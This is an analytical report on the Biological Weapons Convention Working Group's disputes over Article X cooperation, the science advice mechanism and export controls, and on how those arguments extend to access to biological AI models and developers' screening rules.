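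Delegates then disagreed about whether the advisory group "may", "should" or "will" produce a factual report on cooperation. According to the United Nations transcript of the final afternoon, the United States and Germany asked for "may" and Iran for "will", while France suggested keeping all three options open. "May" would let a state that disliked the likely contents argue that no report was necessary, while "will" would guarantee importing states a report in which to record their complaints, but not a ruling on them. The session ended without agreement on either point.

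### The position before the last session

At the close in August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text in plenary or informally, up from about 75 percent in February. This figure overstates the progress because it counts words, and the disputed words concern who decides, who pays and what importing states may complain about. The agreement is also provisional, so any state can reopen any paragraph if the whole report fails.

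More than one side is responsible for the delay. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, and reports that their ministers agreed shortly before the August meeting to cooperate more closely in the BWC and other forums. But the United States alone blocked the language on outside funding, and it also held up the advisory group's tasks.

As of 5 December 2026, the Working Group had not adopted a final report and had only one session left, opening on 7 December. If the group agrees there, the chair wants the Tenth Review Conference to put parts of the package into effect immediately in 2027, rather than leave them for the next conference in 2032.

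Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie reports that a few delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would work better, and he considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, the obvious candidate. That treaty has no equivalent of Article X, so the NAM group would lose its main legal argument on transfers if the talks moved there. This gives the group a reason to accept a weak mechanism in December.

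## How the dispute reached AI and emerging biotechnology

AI has entered the Article X dispute mostly by implication. Officials have raised AI at BWC meetings, and NAM states have argued for decades about access to new biology, but observers largely have to infer the argument connecting them from positions NAM states take on other subjects.

### Who has named AI

In August 2023 the Working Group spent three days on scientific developments and a fourth on the proposed science advice mechanism. According to CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024), delegates discussing scientific developments referred most often to papers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Iran. In CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), Guthrie lists the Iranian paper under both cooperation and science, so Iran probably treated the two subjects together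 from the start. His summaries seldom name speakers, and a delegation may have raised AI without his recording it.

The clearest reference to AI at the August 2024 session was Guthrie's own. He used AI to show why spotting a new development isn't enough, since someone must also work out what it means for the treaty. His summary of the debate does not mention AI. Delegates mainly discussed the structure, cost and membership of the science advice mechanism.

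Uganda's statement for the NAM group in August 2025 included a section on science, but CBW Events does not describe its content. Some delegates in the same debate said that promoting responsible innovation would support the right to peaceful uses under Article X, but that it would have to be done in ways that suit the very different conditions in which scientists work. The reported debate came no closer than this to linking controls on AI-era biotechnology to Article X, and these remarks concerned science in general.

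Other references to AI come from single states or from outside the formal talks. Bangladesh, in a general disarmament statement that also endorsed the NAM position, named AI and biotechnology among technologies that offer "unlimited potential for human advancement and economic growth" but bring new risks. Its concern extended well beyond biology, to autonomous weapons and cyber capabilities. In 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. His plan treats AI as a tool for enforcing the treaty rather than a technology to share or restrict. Guthrie asked whether governments would trust a system whose reasoning they could not inspect. United Nations' *AI and the BWC* (2025) lists a side event of that name scheduled for 11 December 2025, during the Working Group's seventh session.

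The most prominent statement came on 17 August 2026 from the Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer. He pointed to recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. In an early example from September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to write genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. CBW Events quotes Meyer as saying "the convergence of AI and biology is creating new security challenges", along with opportunities for science and medicine. He warned of a gap between these capabilities and governments' collective ability to prevent their misuse.

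NAM states usually complain about a different gap, the one between countries that have advanced biology and countries that don't. Meyer was also speaking as chair, so his remarks commit neither Brazil nor the NAM group. In CBW Events' reports on the two sessions held so far in 2026, AI comes up only in his opening remarks, not in the disputes over wording.

### How the case against export controls carries over

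Laboratories can use biological AI models, which are trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, to narrow thousands of possible vaccine ingredients to a few worth testing. Those that lack the models, computing power or trained staff must test more ingredients by hand or give up. If access stays this uneven, AI could widen the gap in capability that NAM states want Article X to reduce.

Most developers of the strongest AI models are based in a few countries. When those developers or their governments decide which users to trust, scientists elsewhere can object, as NAM states do about the Australia Group, that a minority writes the rules and most of the people affected have no say in them. That objection would imply that states should agree on limits for AI in biology only if they also agree on access for peaceful users, training, and seats for developing countries in the body that assesses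 the risks. NAM members have asked for all three in other contexts. The combined argument about AI is inferred from those demands, and the group is not known to have adopted it.

China is outside the Australia Group and often sides with importing states in Geneva, but it is also a leading supplier of AI models, many of which anyone can download. A dispute over AI access would therefore divide states somewhat differently from the dispute over fermenters.

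Western states have not had to answer the argument in this form. CBW Events reports that in August 2025 some delegations stressed early warning of new threats while others stressed the benefits for cooperation, and that neither side criticised the other. The Western reply on exports would still apply, because Article III forbids assistance to a weapons programme in any form. A government that knowingly let such a programme use an AI model to design a more dangerous pathogen would be as responsible as one that sold it a fermenter.

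### Whether Article X covers models and data

Under Article X, states promise to exchange information as well as goods for the peaceful use of microbes and toxins. Biological datasets fit this description best, because a collection of virus genomes, or of measurements showing how mutations change a virus, is scientific information in the ordinary sense.

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers, are harder to classify. Laboratories can send them to each other as files, like other information, but nobody can read them as a scientific finding, and a laboratory uses them much as it uses a machine. This may not matter much, since Article X covers equipment as well as information. The article's stated purpose, the use of biological agents, is a more serious limit. A model built to predict how bacterial proteins behave clearly serves that purpose,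 while a general chatbot that also answers questions about biology does so only in part.

Many developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet instead. Users send questions and receive answers, which looks more like a service than an exchange of information or equipment. Charging for access hardly breaches Article X, which does not require anyone to give goods away. A poor country could make a stronger case from the duty to help others develop biology for peaceful ends, though that duty binds only states "in a position to do so" and lets them choose the form of their help.

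### Whether a company's rules count

Article X binds states, but companies control access to many of the strongest AI models. CBW Events points out that the treaty's provisions cover all activities within a member state, not just the government's own. This is clearest in Article IV, which requires each state to prevent anyone on its territory from making biological weapons. The duty in Article X is looser, because a state that undertakes to "facilitate" exchange does not promise that every firm will serve every customer. International law also generally holds a state responsible for a private firm's decision only if the state directed or controlled it.

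Whether Article X applies therefore depends largely on why the firm refused. If a law or licensing rule required the refusal, the government has restricted the exchange and Article X applies much as it does to the export of a fermenter. If the firm acted on its own policy, an importing state could at most complain that the firm's government did nothing to help. Voluntary guidance falls between these cases, because officials recommend safeguards and firms adopt them to avoid regulation or bad publicity. A government could influence most of the market this way and still say it had not refused anyone.

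The Australia Group's controls already cover some new biotechnology. Its equipment list includes automated machines that assemble DNA above a set length and accuracy. It also lists software that is designed for those machines and can turn digital sequences into working genetic parts. A stand-alone AI model that only proposes sequences would probably not be covered by that entry. The group's controls on technology might cover a model that gave specific help in producing a listed pathogen. But they generally exempt information already in the public domain, so most models that anyone can download would be exempt. The catch-all clause could apply if the exporter had reason to suspect a weapons programme.

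An export licence applies only to buyers abroad, whereas an AI developer may screen domestic and foreign users by the same rules, which weakens the NAM's charge of discrimination. The charge is stronger if the rules require things that poor institutions rarely have, such as a full-time biosafety officer or membership of a recognised research network. Some developers also limit the model itself. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, was developed without training data from viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. This restricts everyone equally, although it may most disadvantage the countries where those viruses do the most harm.

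A supplier has more reason to be cautious about releasing an AI model's weights than about exporting a fermenter. An exporter can inspect a fermenter after delivery, but a user who has downloaded weights can pass on any number of copies, and the developer cannot recall them. Developers can avoid this problem by providing access over the internet, which lets them monitor how people use the model and cut off anyone who misuses it. This helps NAM states by making it safer for suppliers to accept customers they have doubts about, but it also leaves those customers permanently dependent on the supplier.

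### A restricted model for the vaccine institute

The cholera-vaccine institute would face a different kind of refusal if it applied to use a restricted AI model. Its scientists want to predict which changes to a bacterial protein would make a vaccine work against more strains. The same model could help someone make a toxin more harmful, so its developer admits only users whose identity and purpose it can check. The developer would turn the institute down because it could not tell who else at the shared military site might log in.

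No licensing officer was involved, so there may be no official for the institute's government to approach. The dispute procedure the NAM group proposed in 2016 would not help much, since it deals with refusals by states, and the firm's home government could truthfully say it had denied nothing. If the firm had instead excluded the institute's whole country to comply with sanctions, the refusal would result from a state's decision, and the complaint under Article X would be clearer.

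The institute has more room for compromise than it had with the fermenter. The firm could run the analysis and return only the results. It could also give two named scientists access to the model, log their questions and switch off the functions that deal with toxins. The proposed cooperation mechanism could pay for training and computing time, but it could not make the firm accept the institute. The institute could also try a freely available model, which may be less capable but doesn't require an application.

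### Two mechanisms tied together

The clearest practical link between new science and Article X is the design of the science advice mechanism. CBW Events judged in 2024 that states were unlikely to adopt either this mechanism or the cooperation mechanism without the other. In August 2026 delegates reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms would mirror each other.

The pairing of scientific review with cooperation predates the recent concern about AI. A Western government that wants expert warnings about AI-designed pathogens must also accept a body for cooperation, and a NAM government that wants cooperation must accept regular scrutiny of new science. This gives importing states some leverage over AI policy, even if they never mention AI. But a quarrel over sanctions or donors can also delay advice that nearly everyone wants.

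The mechanism would have a large Review Group, open to experts from all member states, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 people serving in a personal capacity. Temporary working groups would study particular topics, with AI an obvious candidate. Under terms provisionally agreed in August, the Review Group would report to members every year, and each Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. Annual reports would suit AI much better than the present arrangement, in which states look briefly at new science every five years.

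States have been less willing to let experts choose what to study. CBW Events reports that in February 2026 some delegates wanted Review Conferences to set the broad themes by consensus. Delegates also disagreed about whether a temporary group would need a Review Conference's approval or whether the annual Meeting of States Parties could create one. The draft allowed the mechanism's chair to propose a group in writing, and the proposal would go ahead unless a state objected. A single government could therefore block a study of AI proposed this way.

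Iran's position on scope might also narrow such a study. In December 2025 it argued that biological developments with a significant chemical aspect belong under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Guthrie replied that if chemical experts reasoned the same way, neither treaty would cover work that combines the two fields. AI models that design toxins could then fall outside both treaties.

Scientists have already tried out a version of the mechanism on AI. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes a simulation that the partnership, a global network of science academies, held in Trieste on 27 and 28 February 2024. Experts from all five UN regional groups discussed the benefits and risks of AI for biosecurity and for international cooperation. The exercise put AI and cooperation on one agenda, which the states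 themselves have not clearly done, but it bound no government.

### Seats for developing countries

Many delegations want the mechanism's experts to come from all regions. The BWC's regional groups are a poor basis for this because the NAM group includes most of the developing world. In August 2025, delegates most often suggested using the five UN regional groups instead, which separate Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America.

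The United States has opposed the language on representation. In February 2026 it wanted to delete every reference to equitable geographical and gender representation. In August, Niger proposed changing "with due reflection of" to "reflecting" in the passage on selecting experts, so that the text would describe equitable geographical representation as a result and not an aspiration. CBW Events records that the United States was the only delegation not to join a consensus on the passage.

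The debate resumed on 21 August over a new text Pakistan had drafted after small-group talks. Spain objected first because it thought the draft weakened the language on gender balance. In the United Nations transcript, Panama said that Latin America, Africa and Europe have different vulnerabilities and that regions left out of the group would bear the risk. Uganda said it would be shocked if experts discussed the outbreaks that affect it without anyone from Uganda or similar countries present. Cuba and Togo also wanted geographical balance. Pakistan withdrew the question for further consultation, and it was still unresolved when the session closed.

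None of these speakers mentioned AI in that exchange, but their reasoning applies well to it. An expert from a country with frequent cholera outbreaks is more likely to notice if a proposed limit on AI models would also block work on diagnostics. Many delegates in February accepted that reports could set out conflicting views, so such an expert could put an objection on record without persuading the rest of the committee.

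The best argument for the American position is probably that a committee of 25 needs the strongest specialists it can find, and many of those in AI work in a few countries. But many of them also work for the companies whose models the committee would assess. Delegates have agreed that experts must act as individuals, but in August they could not agree on what should happen to an expert who fails to declare a conflict of interest. Choosing from more countries would reduce such conflicts a little, although regional balance cannot guarantee that members know much about AI.

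In August 2024 some delegations warned that the costs of participation would favour richer countries. By February 2026 delegates had provisionally agreed to fund the Reporting Committee's experts from assessed contributions. Temporary groups would use both assessed and voluntary contributions, so a study of AI by one of them could still depend partly on donors.

### The Tianjin guidelines and national circumstances

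Codes of conduct can limit risk without blocking sales to anyone. In 2021, Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership developed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles that institutions can use to write codes for their scientists. The guidelines are voluntary, and under them, researchers everywhere should consider how others might misuse their work. That makes them easier to reconcile with Article X than a control list that only some states have written.

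Even so, states have disagreed over the guidelines. At the 2022 Review Conference, the United States supported endorsing them. In December 2025 it refused to accept a paragraph that endorsed only these guidelines, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them. CBW Events reports that China first wanted the Working Group to "endorse" the guidelines and regarded "acknowledge" as the weakest verb it could accept, while Iran wanted the group merely to "take note" of them. Iran, a leading critic of export controls, was thus asking for weaker support for a voluntary alternative to such controls. The dispute seems to be more about relations between governments and who gets credit for the guidelines than about access to biology.

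Delegates have also debated how far common rules should allow for national circumstances. CBW Events describes a long-standing view that no single approach to carrying out the treaty suits every legal and political system. In December 2025 Russia wanted the text to label some measures "voluntary", while western European delegations thought that "encourage" already made this clear. For AI, such flexibility would let a country with few specialists adopt simpler safeguards than the United States, but an exporting state could also cite its own circumstances to justify tighter limits on foreign users.

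Many delegates prefer to leave particular technologies out of the text. When the chair's draft of August 2025 named some, several delegates asked for "technology-agnostic" wording that would not become outdated. The BWC lists no technologies, and Guthrie notes that many analysts credit this for the treaty's continued relevance after five decades. General wording would cover AI without naming it, but it would leave open whether refusing access to a model counts as a restriction on transfers. A state that wanted it to count would have to argue for that after the text was agreed.
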